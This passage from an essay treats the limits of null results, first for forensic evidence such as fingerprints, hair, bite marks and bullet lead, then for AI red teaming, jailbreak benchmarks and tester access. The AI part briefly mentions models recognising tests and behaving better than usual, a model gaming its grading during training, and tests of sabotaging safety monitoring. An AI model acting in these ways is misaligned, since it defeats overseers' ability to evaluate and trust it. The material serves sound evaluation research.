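That date applies only to Australia, since American lawyers had been asking since soon after *Daubert*. *Fingerprint comparison and adversarialism* (Edmond, Cunliffe and Hamer, 2020) found almost 300 English decisions that discussed fingerprint evidence, but none in which a lawyer requested, or a court required, independent evidence that the method was valid. Both searches could miss a challenge that ended in an acquittal, because English and Australian juries don't give reasons and the prosecution can rarely appeal. The researchers thought there were unlikely to be many such cases. Other lawyers never learned from any that did occur.

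In the single Australian challenge, a well-prepared lawyer exposed gaps in a fingerprint examiner's knowledge. Police accused JP, a child, of breaking into a house, and the case rested on one thumbprint. JP's barrister had read a guide to cross-examining forensic scientists and questioned the examiner in detail about error rates and bias. The examiner had not heard of the main scientific reviews of his field, but he was "100 per cent" confident and denied that he could have made a mistake in this case or any other.

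The magistrate found that the examiner's opinion "was not shaken" and convicted JP. The magistrate also complained that there was "no chance to actually test the validity of those arguments" in the scientific reviews. An appeal court held that the examiner's written report was inadmissible by itself because it gave a conclusion without reasons. But the examiner had given his reasons when JP's barrister questioned him, so the defence's own challenge supplied what the prosecution's report lacked, and the court accepted the evidence. The print was clear and shared 35 features with JP's, so the identification may well have been correct, but neither court learned how often such identifications are wrong.

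Even a successful challenge could have little effect on later cases. In *Ghebrat v The Queen* (2011), an appeal court in the Australian state of Victoria ordered a retrial, partly because the judge had left the jury with the impression that a fingerprint match was certain. Edmond reads the decision as making the usual style of fingerprint testimony inadmissible in Victoria. When he checked a legal database some years later, he found no other criminal court that had cited it.

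English sentencing gave defendants a further reason not to dispute fingerprint matches. A defendant who pleads guilty early receives a shorter sentence, but judges often reduced the discount for those who waited until the police had a match. In one such case, *R v Lang*, the judge called a plea after a match "virtually unavoidable". A defendant who disputed a match and lost normally got no discount.

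The first reported English decision to examine the accuracy of a fingerprint match came in Gilbert McNamee's second appeal, in 1998. A jury had convicted him in 1987 of conspiring to cause explosions for the IRA, partly because of a thumbprint on a battery. No fingerprint examiner gave evidence in person at the trial. At the appeal, 14 examiners gave evidence about the thumbprint over seven days. They counted anywhere from 5 to 16 matching features, and four heads of police fingerprint bureaux said the print was too poor to compare safely with anything. The court called the disagreement worrying and quashed the conviction.

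In *Forensic Science Evidence and the Limits of Cross-Examination*, Edmond, Cunliffe and colleagues (2019) attribute the shortage of serious challenges to defence lawyers' lack of money and scientific skill, rather than to the quality of the methods. They are probably right, and JP's case suggests that judges lack the skill too. Edmond also accepts that fingerprint comparison is basically valid, but he objects that for a century the courts had no good way of knowing this.

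### How often examiners are wrong

In 2011, researchers from the FBI and Noblis ran the first large direct test, giving 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one clear print from a known finger. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose many of the other pairs by searching the FBI's database for lookalikes, so that the test would resemble difficult casework. Examiners first decided whether a print was good enough to compare, then declared a match, ruled out a match or called the comparison inconclusive.

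The two error rates are calculated from different sets of comparisons. Examiners made 4,083 comparisons between usable prints from different fingers and declared a match in six, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They made 5,969 comparisons between usable prints from the same finger and wrongly ruled out a match in 450, a false negative rate of 7.5%. Missed matches are therefore far more common than false ones, but they rarely come up in court. A guilty person has no reason to complain about a missed match, and an innocent defendant may never learn that a print could have pointed to somebody else.

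In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which reviewed the fingerprint and DNA studies, calculated the false positive rate without the comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive, because juries normally hear about firm conclusions. The same six errors, out of 3,628 comparisons, gave a rate of 1 in 604. Since six errors are too few for a precise estimate, PCAST also calculated the highest rate the data could reasonably support, which was 1 in 306.

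PCAST treated a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police in the same way. The 109 examiners reached 995 firm conclusions about prints from different sources, and 42 of these were false matches, or 1 in 24. Legal Desire's *How Accurate Is Fingerprint Evidence?* (2026) calls this rate concerning. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger. PCAST reported the rate without them but objected to dropping them, since examiners can make clerical errors in real cases too.

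| Study and method of counting | False matches | Estimated rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, including inconclusive answers | 6 of 4,083 | 1 in 681 | 1 in 345 |
| FBI and Noblis, firm conclusions only | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, firm conclusions only | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

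A juror wants to know the chance that a declared match is wrong, which none of these rates measures. That chance also depends on how often the prints being compared come from the same finger. In the FBI study, they did in 59% of the comparisons above, and only six of 3,669 declared matches were wrong. If they had in only 10%, and examiners had been just as accurate on each kind of pair, about 2% of declared matches would have been wrong. A laboratory that checks many candidates from database searches could be closer to 10% than to 59%.

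The examiners in the FBI study were volunteers who knew they were taking a test, a weakness that blind proficiency tests avoid. They also worked alone, but laboratories usually have a second examiner verify a match. No two examiners in the study made the same error, so independent verification would have caught all six false matches. The FBI had also verified its mistaken Mayfield match, but the verifiers knew the first examiner's conclusion.

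PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was "a foundationally valid subjective methodology", but that its false positive rate was "substantial" and probably higher than many jurors would expect. Hamilton could not have learned from a century of trials whether examiners made a false match in one comparison in 604 or one in 24, because almost no evidence of either rate would have appeared in court.

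### Hair, bite marks and bullet lead

Courts applied the same reasoning to methods that worked much less well. For most of the twentieth century, they let analysts who had compared hairs under a microscope tell juries that a hair from the crime scene was like the defendant's. The FBI made these comparisons from the 1930s and trained hundreds of state analysts. But nobody knew how common any combination of colour, thickness and pigment was, so analysts had no basis for telling a jury that a similar hair was unlikely to come from somebody else.

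In 1995, before DNA testing had discredited microscopic hair comparison, federal judge Frank Seay ruled that the method was too unreliable to use. He ordered a new trial for Ron Williamson, who was on death row in Oklahoma for a murder, partly because of hair evidence. An appeals court upheld the new trial because Williamson's lawyer had been ineffective, but held that Seay had applied the wrong legal standard to the hair evidence. A lawyer looking for precedents against hair comparison would then have found that a higher court had rejected the best one. In 1999, DNA tests showed that none of the hairs were Williamson's, and he went free.

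By then the FBI could test DNA from a hair without its root. In 2002, its scientists reported on 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a known person under the microscope. DNA showed that nine of them, or 11%, came from somebody else. That figure is the share of declared associations that were wrong, so it isn't comparable with the fingerprint false positive rates above. The results do show that microscopic comparison could narrow down the possible sources of a hair, but was much too weak to support the claims that analysts were making.

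The extent of those claims became public in 2015, after DNA had cleared several men in Washington, DC, whom juries had convicted with the help of FBI hair testimony. The FBI reviewed old transcripts with the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, and an association of defence lawyers. FBI examiners had given hair testimony that helped the prosecution in 268 trials, and in 257 of them (96%) they had made at least one scientifically invalid statement. Thirty-five of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and nine of those had been executed. A false statement about how rare a hair is does not prove that the defendant was innocent, but defence lawyers and judges had let the errors stand in all 257 trials, many of which had gone through several appeals.

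Bite-mark evidence began with even less scientific support. In 1954 a Texas court accepted a comparison between a suspect's teeth and a bite in a piece of cheese. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court admitted a comparison with a bite on a murder victim's nose, although it recognised that there was no established science of identifying people from bites. Other courts followed *Marx*, often when the bites were much less clear, and by the 1990s they treated the method as settled.

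DNA also exposed errors in bite-mark comparison. Ray Krone went to death row in Arizona in 1992 because a dentist matched his teeth to marks on a murdered woman. He won a retrial, where his experts disputed the match, but the jury convicted him again. In 2002, DNA from the victim's clothing pointed to another man. Krone had money from a relative and qualified experts, but the jurors had to choose between dentists without any data on how often dentists were right.

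In a study reported in 2015, about 40 board-certified forensic dentists looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They first judged whether each photograph contained enough information to decide if the injury was a human bite, and they were unanimous in just four cases. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from scientifically valid and unlikely ever to become so. Courts had by then accepted bite-mark evidence for about 60 years, and some continued to admit it after the report.

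Bullet lead analysis relied on accurate chemical measurements, which may have made it harder to challenge. From the 1960s, FBI chemists measured traces of elements such as antimony and copper in the lead of bullets from crime scenes. If bullets from the suspect's home contained the same traces, examiners testified that they probably came from the same batch as the crime scene bullets, or even the same box. The examiners wrongly assumed that each batch was distinctive and that a box held bullets from only one batch.

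Few defence lawyers could have known how factories make bullets. William Tobin, who had been the FBI's chief metallurgist, studied lead from manufacturers with other researchers after he retired. They found that different batches could be indistinguishable and that one box could contain bullets from several batches. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reported that a single batch of lead could produce anything from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets. The FBI abandoned bullet lead analysis in 2005, after about 40 years. By its own count, it had analysed lead in some 2,500 cases since the early 1980s and presented the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them.

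The decisive evidence about all these methods came from laboratories and factories. Courts had admitted hair, bite-mark and bullet-lead evidence for decades and could have cited the same lack of successful challenges that impressed Hamilton. A judge in 1990 who compared the case law on fingerprints and bite marks would have had little reason to guess that one method was far better than the other.

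Garrett and Peter Neufeld covered many of these methods in a 2009 study. They obtained transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA later cleared. Analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of these trials. A few rogue analysts can't explain this, because the testimony came from 72 analysts who worked for 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states. More than half of the trials that involved blood typing contained invalid testimony, as did over a third of those that involved hair. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts and seldom called experts of their own. In the few cases where they objected, judges seldom acted on the objection.

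The sample covers mainly rapes and murders that left biological evidence. Mistakes were most likely to come to light in these cases, usually through a new technology. DNA testing can rarely reveal a mistake in a burglary case, where a fingerprint may be the only evidence.

### State v. Lee

Fingerprints were the only evidence that linked French Lee to the New Jersey restaurant burglaries mentioned earlier. Before his trial in 2023, his lawyer asked the judge to exclude them. The lawyer summarised the PCAST report and a critical 2009 report from the National Academy of Sciences, but had no expert to call. The two sides agreed that a hearing with witnesses was unnecessary. As Rabner recounts, the trial judge observed that New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for over 100 years and that Lee "has not pointed to any cases" in which a court held the standard method unreliable. The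 judge admitted the evidence, and the jury convicted Lee.

An appeals court reversed the convictions because there had been no hearing on reliability. The State took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court with a respectable argument. *Supplemental Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (Feigenbaum, Shultz and Caroccia, 2025) cited a review by Brandon Garrett, who had co-written the 2009 study. The review covered 316 state and federal rulings on fingerprint evidence since *Daubert*, and no jurisdiction treated the evidence as inadmissible. When New Jersey adopted its own version of the *Daubert* test in 2023, its Supreme Court said that earlier approvals would stand unless the underlying science had changed. The State argued that Lee had not shown any such change.

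The lawyers also explained how much time and effort a hearing can take. In the New Jersey case that led to the new test, which concerned police officers trained to recognise drug use, the hearing took 42 days and involved 16 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. The case began with a traffic stop in 2015 and ended in 2023. If every defendant could demand such a hearing for every established method, courts would spend years confirming what they already knew. Even the academics who supported Lee's appeal described fingerprint comparison as more reliable than most forensic methods, and PCAST had called it valid.

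This is a good argument against repeating a thorough hearing, but no reported New Jersey case had reviewed one. The 316 rulings are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a judge who examined an unreliable method afresh would have a 20% chance of excluding it. If 316 judges each did so, at least one would almost certainly exclude it. If only the first judge examined it and the other 315 followed that ruling, there would be an 80% chance that all 316 admitted it, and their rulings together would be no stronger evidence than the first. Garrett's review, which Rabner quotes, found that many judges "relied on prior precedent" or took the method's admissibility as known, though some recent hearings have been more thorough.

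Two judges in the review had excluded the evidence. One, Pollak, reversed himself. The other, a Maryland judge, barred a fingerprint match in a murder case in 2007, but federal prosecutors then took over the case and a federal judge let the evidence in. The State mentioned both rulings but didn't count them against the consensus because neither had lasted.

Cole and colleagues objected that the State cited fingerprinting's record of winning admissibility disputes as a reason not to hold an admissibility hearing. They opposed what they called a "century exception" for evidence that courts have used for a long time. They also argued that the science had plainly changed, since early courts relied on claims that the fingerprint profession no longer makes.

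In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that a hearing was necessary. Rabner wrote that Lee had raised "legitimate issues that warrant further evaluation" and that the trial judge had to assess them instead of relying on historical practice. The four federal appeal rulings the State had cited at trial all predated the PCAST report, and two also predated the 2009 report, so those judges could not have considered the error rates that PCAST highlighted. The agreement between the lawyers did not settle the matter, because checking reliability was the judge's duty.

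Rabner had some sympathy for the trial judge. A lawyer with no witnesses had asked the judge to bar a long-accepted form of evidence. Rabner advised defence lawyers to consult the forensic unit of the state's public defender. That would help with the shortage of expertise, at least in states that have such a unit. Other courts are also insisting on hearings. Connecticut's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in a murder case because the trial judge had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot-residue evidence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science*.

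Lee may still lose. The State's examiner found between 18 and 34 matching features on each of five prints, from at least three fingers, which is much stronger evidence than the single print in JP's case. The five matches aren't fully independent, because the same examiner compared all of them with the same suspect's prints. But a court seems unlikely to exclude fingerprint evidence completely after PCAST found the method valid. Limits on what examiners may tell juries are more plausible. The trial judge had already told the examiner to speak of a reasonable degree of probability instead of a 100% match.

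If the court finds the fingerprint evidence unreliable after the hearing, Lee's convictions cannot stand, because the jury had no other evidence connecting him with the burglaries. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct the hearing between 1 September 2026 and 1 March 2027. He is to report on whether the evidence in Lee's trial was reliable enough to admit, what limits should apply to such evidence and whether juries need new instructions about it. An editor's note to Ankney's *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* suggests that the findings and the court's final ruling could change how New Jersey courts admit fingerprint evidence and how lawyers present it. By early December 2026, Messano had not published any findings.

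## How many failed attempts an AI safety test needs

When testers look for failures in an AI model and find none, the number of attempts limits what the result can show. About 300 attempts without a failure can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. AI developers can run the same kind of test thousands of times and count the failures, whereas for most of the century in which courts accepted fingerprint matches, nobody counted how often examiners were wrong.

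### The rule of three

By the same formula as for court cases, a model that fails each independent trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials. If p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1%. After 100,000, it is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

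Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures in use. A service that answers a billion queries a day and fails once in 33,000 queries would produce about 30,000 failures a day. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would, after 100,000 trials without a failure, see only an even chance of no failures in the next 100,000, which the service would handle in about nine seconds.

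### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every ten billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. By the rule of three, showing the required rate through a test with no failures would take about three times as long.

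Fixing errors as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of the 23 errors would take about 340,000 years.

They also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody could show that the programs failed independently. The same problem arises with layered AI safeguards. If a model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers, the chance of a request getting past both is one in a million only if the two fail independently. But a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may also produce an answer that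 gets past the filter.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that developers of the most critical software usually did not rigorously demonstrate that it met its reliability target. Developers can also support such claims by analysing how the system works, but this has a poor record too. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini noted that expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable enough for a system to operate "are so often wrong".

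Language models are easier to test than flight controls, because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to test in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day in use and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure in about 1.3 years, even at the low failure rate required of aircraft. But they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because judging whether a long answer about chemistry is dangerous may require a chemist.

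### What 520 clean prompts show

Kaur (2026) applied the likelihood ratio to AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. Kaur assumed that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. She chose a twofold difference because halving a risk is the most common claim in safety reports.

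The unsafe model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts (0.999⁵²⁰), and the acceptable one has a 77% chance (0.9995⁵²⁰). Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who started from even odds should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%. Even if the alternative were a model that never failed, the ratio would be 0.59 and the estimate would fall only to 37%.

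The table shows how many clean prompts Kaur's formula requires to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe, if an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
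| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much a regulator should want testing to lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one, should want the odds divided by 100. AdvBench is too small for that at any of the unsafe rates in the table, although it can divide the odds by more than 10 when the rate is 1 in 100.

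Kaur assumes that a developer can afford at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that budget, a benchmark with no failures cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the unsafe model fails on fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts. Dividing the odds by 100 requires an unsafe model that fails on at least about 1 in 11,000. Kaur presents this as an impossibility result, but it depends on the budget. If one AI model wrote the prompts and another judged the answers, a developer might afford ten million, which would lower the threshold for halving the odds to about 1 in 7.2 million. But ten million prompts from one model might be so similar that they amounted to far fewer independent trials.

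### When a clean result outweighs a failure

One failure is often, but not always, stronger evidence than a clean result. The next table shows the chance that a model is unsafe given its results on 520 prompts, starting from even odds and again assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
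| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 500 | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

When the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean result barely changes the chance, while one failure raises it from 50% to 66%. At 1 in 500, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 1 in 750. This rate is lower for larger benchmarks.

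Kaur stresses that if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. That is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. In 520 prompts, an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure is fewer than either would usually produce. One failure favours the acceptable model at any rate above about 1 in 375. The range in which a single failure counts against the model but a clean result outweighs it is therefore narrow, from about 1 in 750 to 1 in 375.

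A single failure can also settle whether a model is capable of producing a harmful answer, which clean results cannot do. If a model once gives working instructions for a nerve agent and the testers can reproduce the answer, they know it has that capability. For a catastrophic harm, this may matter more than how often the model fails.

### Why an attack that beats every model is a poor test

Kaur's formula also covers skilled attackers who adapt to the model. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A benchmark at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower it by the same amount.

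If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its campaigns would rarely fail against either kind of model, and the ratio would be only 0.67. Five independent failed campaigns with this ratio would be slightly weaker evidence than one by the first team. If the team broke both kinds of model equally often, its failures would be no evidence, however high its success rate. One caption in Kaur's paper describes a hundredfold difference between two procedures whose listed values are nearly the same, but the formulas and the main results are correct.

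Developers therefore need to know how often their testers succeed against a model with a known weakness and how often they succeed against an acceptable one. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous capabilities but almost never report how often testers detect them. One way to measure the detection rate is to seed a model with faults and count how many the testers find. The measurement would be too optimistic if the model under test recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

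### What counts as one trial

The contractor Trajectory Labs sent Claude Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests. If these had been independent draws from the requests the model would receive in use, and none had succeeded, the rule of three would put the model's failure rate below about 1 in 2,200. But skilled testers choose each request based on the last answer, so the requests are not independent. Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, and a new trial would begin only when someone started again without knowing what had happened before. After a single failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%. The campaign may still be good evidence that the model is safe, but only if there is reason to think it would have broken an unsafe model.

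Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, because many of their prompts often come from one template. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result rises from 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50.

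Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 test cases, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses it sampled, five per prompt, were harmful. Across nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

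### Estimating what the testers missed

The rule of three uses only the number of trials and the fact that none of them failed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology that uses more of what happens during a test. An ecologist catching insects in a rainforest can use the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a new species, by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the number of insects caught. If many species have been caught only once, there are probably many more that nobody has caught.

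Böhme applied this method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash. The "species" are the paths that inputs take through the code. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library in 12 hours and caused no crashes, but 447 paths had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A first crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a crash should be no higher.

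The rule of three gives a much tighter limit on the crash rate from the same inputs, about 1 in 21 million. Böhme's estimate is mainly useful for showing how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has not yet triggered. After another 12 hours, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

The method assumes that rare paths already found are a good guide to those not yet found, and it covers only inputs the fuzzer can produce. It cannot detect a shared blind spot. It works best if the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs in the same way, but most modern fuzzers concentrate on inputs that have recently reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this raises the chance of finding a given error as the test goes on.

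Later studies found large errors in both directions. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested the Good–Turing estimator on four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find. On average, it overestimated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of between about 125 and 3,600, partly because most new code contains no bug. Their improved estimator still overestimated it by a factor of about 40 to 350. Overestimates are fairly safe because they lead testers to continue for too long. But with fuzzers that adapt, one existing estimator underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 in all eight programs tested, which could lead testers to stop too early.

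Estimates of how much code a fuzzer can ever reach have also been too low. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, compared seven estimators and found that each predicted a maximum that fuzzers later exceeded. In week-long tests of 32 programs, coverage showed clear signs of levelling off in only one. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have proposed experiments to test whether adaptation causes these underestimates, using artificial programs in which all the code is known to be reachable.

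AI red teamers also adapt, since they pursue whatever seems to be working. A company could use the number of kinds of attack that succeeded only once to estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered, but the results from fuzzing suggest that the estimate could be off by more than a factor of 100.

### Forecasting rare answers from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of answering it if asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small chances to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, although testing any single query would almost certainly produce none.

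The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability, p, that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if the model usually refuses.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), so that differences between very small probabilities become visible.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
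4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

For example, we can use the increase from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of 1,000 test queries to forecast the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query in 100,000. This uses much more information than a count of zero failures, because two models could both refuse all 1,000 queries even if one came far closer to answering the worst of them.

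Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. The average error for the worst query was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than judging whole answers. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

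This is impressive for a forecast of failures that hadn't happened yet. A warning from it deserves attention, but a reassuring forecast deserves less because it could be one of the third that are too low. The largest sets of queries were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to forecast the chance that any of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. Both methods assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

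### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often claim that attacks succeed less often against a new model than against an earlier one, rather than that the new model is safe. Supporting even this claim takes more data than it seems to. Kaur calculates that a developer must test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The AdvBench benchmark would detect that fall only 23% of the time.

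More data can't help if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons have this flaw. The first of their two conditions is that the underlying quantities must be comparable. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In AI testing, one team might count an attack as successful only if it works on the first try, while another allows 100 tries. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 1% by the first method and 63% by the second, if the tries were independent.

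It also matters which model the testers used to develop their attacks. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than an earlier model. If testers had developed the attacks on the earlier model and then reused them on Astra, a lower success rate might show only that the two models have different weaknesses. For a fair comparison, they would need to spend the same effort developing attacks against each model.

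The second condition is that the test must identify harmful answers accurately. Developers often leave this judgement to another AI model or to a program that searches for certain phrases. If this judge recognises only half of the harmful answers, finding none in 300 prompts shows that the rate of *recognised* harm is below 1%, so the actual rate could be as high as 2%. If the judge misses one kind of harm completely, the test puts no upper limit on the rate of that kind, however many prompts the developer runs.

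### Test prompts and real use

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a model responds safely to harmful requests in English but always fails when they are in one rare language. A million English prompts without a failure would not reveal this, and the failure rate in use would depend on how many people wrote in that language.

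Kaur compared the wording and meaning of prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This shows that the two benchmarks are poor samples of everyday use, but they are meant to resemble attacks. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check whether they do, and Kaur knew of no public one.

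Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw test queries from past use or run a small trial release. But attackers change their requests once they see what the model refuses, and ordinary users find new tasks for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues therefore also propose monitoring after release. Developers would keep measuring how close real queries come to producing a harmful answer and update the forecast, so they could act before the first failure.

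## How access, time and test awareness limit AI red teaming

How much a test without failures shows also depends on who ran it. Thousands of requests from people who know little chemistry may be weaker evidence about a model's knowledge of nerve agents than a week's work by one chemist. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, note that red teaming has no settled definition and can mean any procedure that might bring out harmful capabilities. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that red teamers found nothing until the developer explains what the red teamers did. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not shown to be low just because none have been identified.

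### What a reader needs to know about the testers

Before giving weight to a null result, meaning a test that looked for failures and found none, a reader should know:

- who the testers were, and who chose and paid them
- how many hours they worked
- what tools and access they had
- whether the model's safeguards were on
- whether they could publish without the developer's approval.

A short red-teaming campaign can easily miss a fault. Suppose a team needs a hypothetical average of 200 hours to break an unsafe model, has the same chance of success in every hour, and never breaks a safe one. In 74 hours, the time that Trajectory Labs spent on Claude Fable 5.1, the team would fail to break an unsafe model 69% of the time. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should still put the chance that it is unsafe at 41%. After 1,000 hours without success,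 that chance would be below 1%. This calculation holds only if the testers keep trying new ideas instead of repeating well-known tricks.

Better tools can matter more than extra hours. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker far outperformed human red teamers. Testers who can read a model's private reasoning or retrain it can also find faults that people using only the public website cannot.

With the safeguards off, testers learn what the model is able and willing to do. If experts can't get dangerous help even then, it matters much less whether an attacker could get round the safeguards. With the safeguards on, testers learn whether those safeguards stopped those attackers. The model may still be capable of causing harm, so a null result from this kind of test depends much more on the attackers' skill. However, a failure found with the safeguards off does not show that an ordinary user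 could cause it.

If a developer could block any unfavourable report, the public would see only null results however unsafe the model was, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Even a right to delay publication can matter, because people may decide to use the model before the report appears.

### How developers word their null results

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limit their claims in a different way. Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.1 covers only critical jailbreaks, and OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is only a comparison with an earlier model. Google (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. That claim covers only the temptations Google thought of. Google also disclosed that in rare cases the model had tried to game its grading during training.

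All three statements can be true and useful, but none means that the model is safe. Evaluators can be more cautious by naming a harm and stating whether the tests were good enough to rule it out. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would help, but they treated weak tests as a reason for caution.

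### New challengers find new failures

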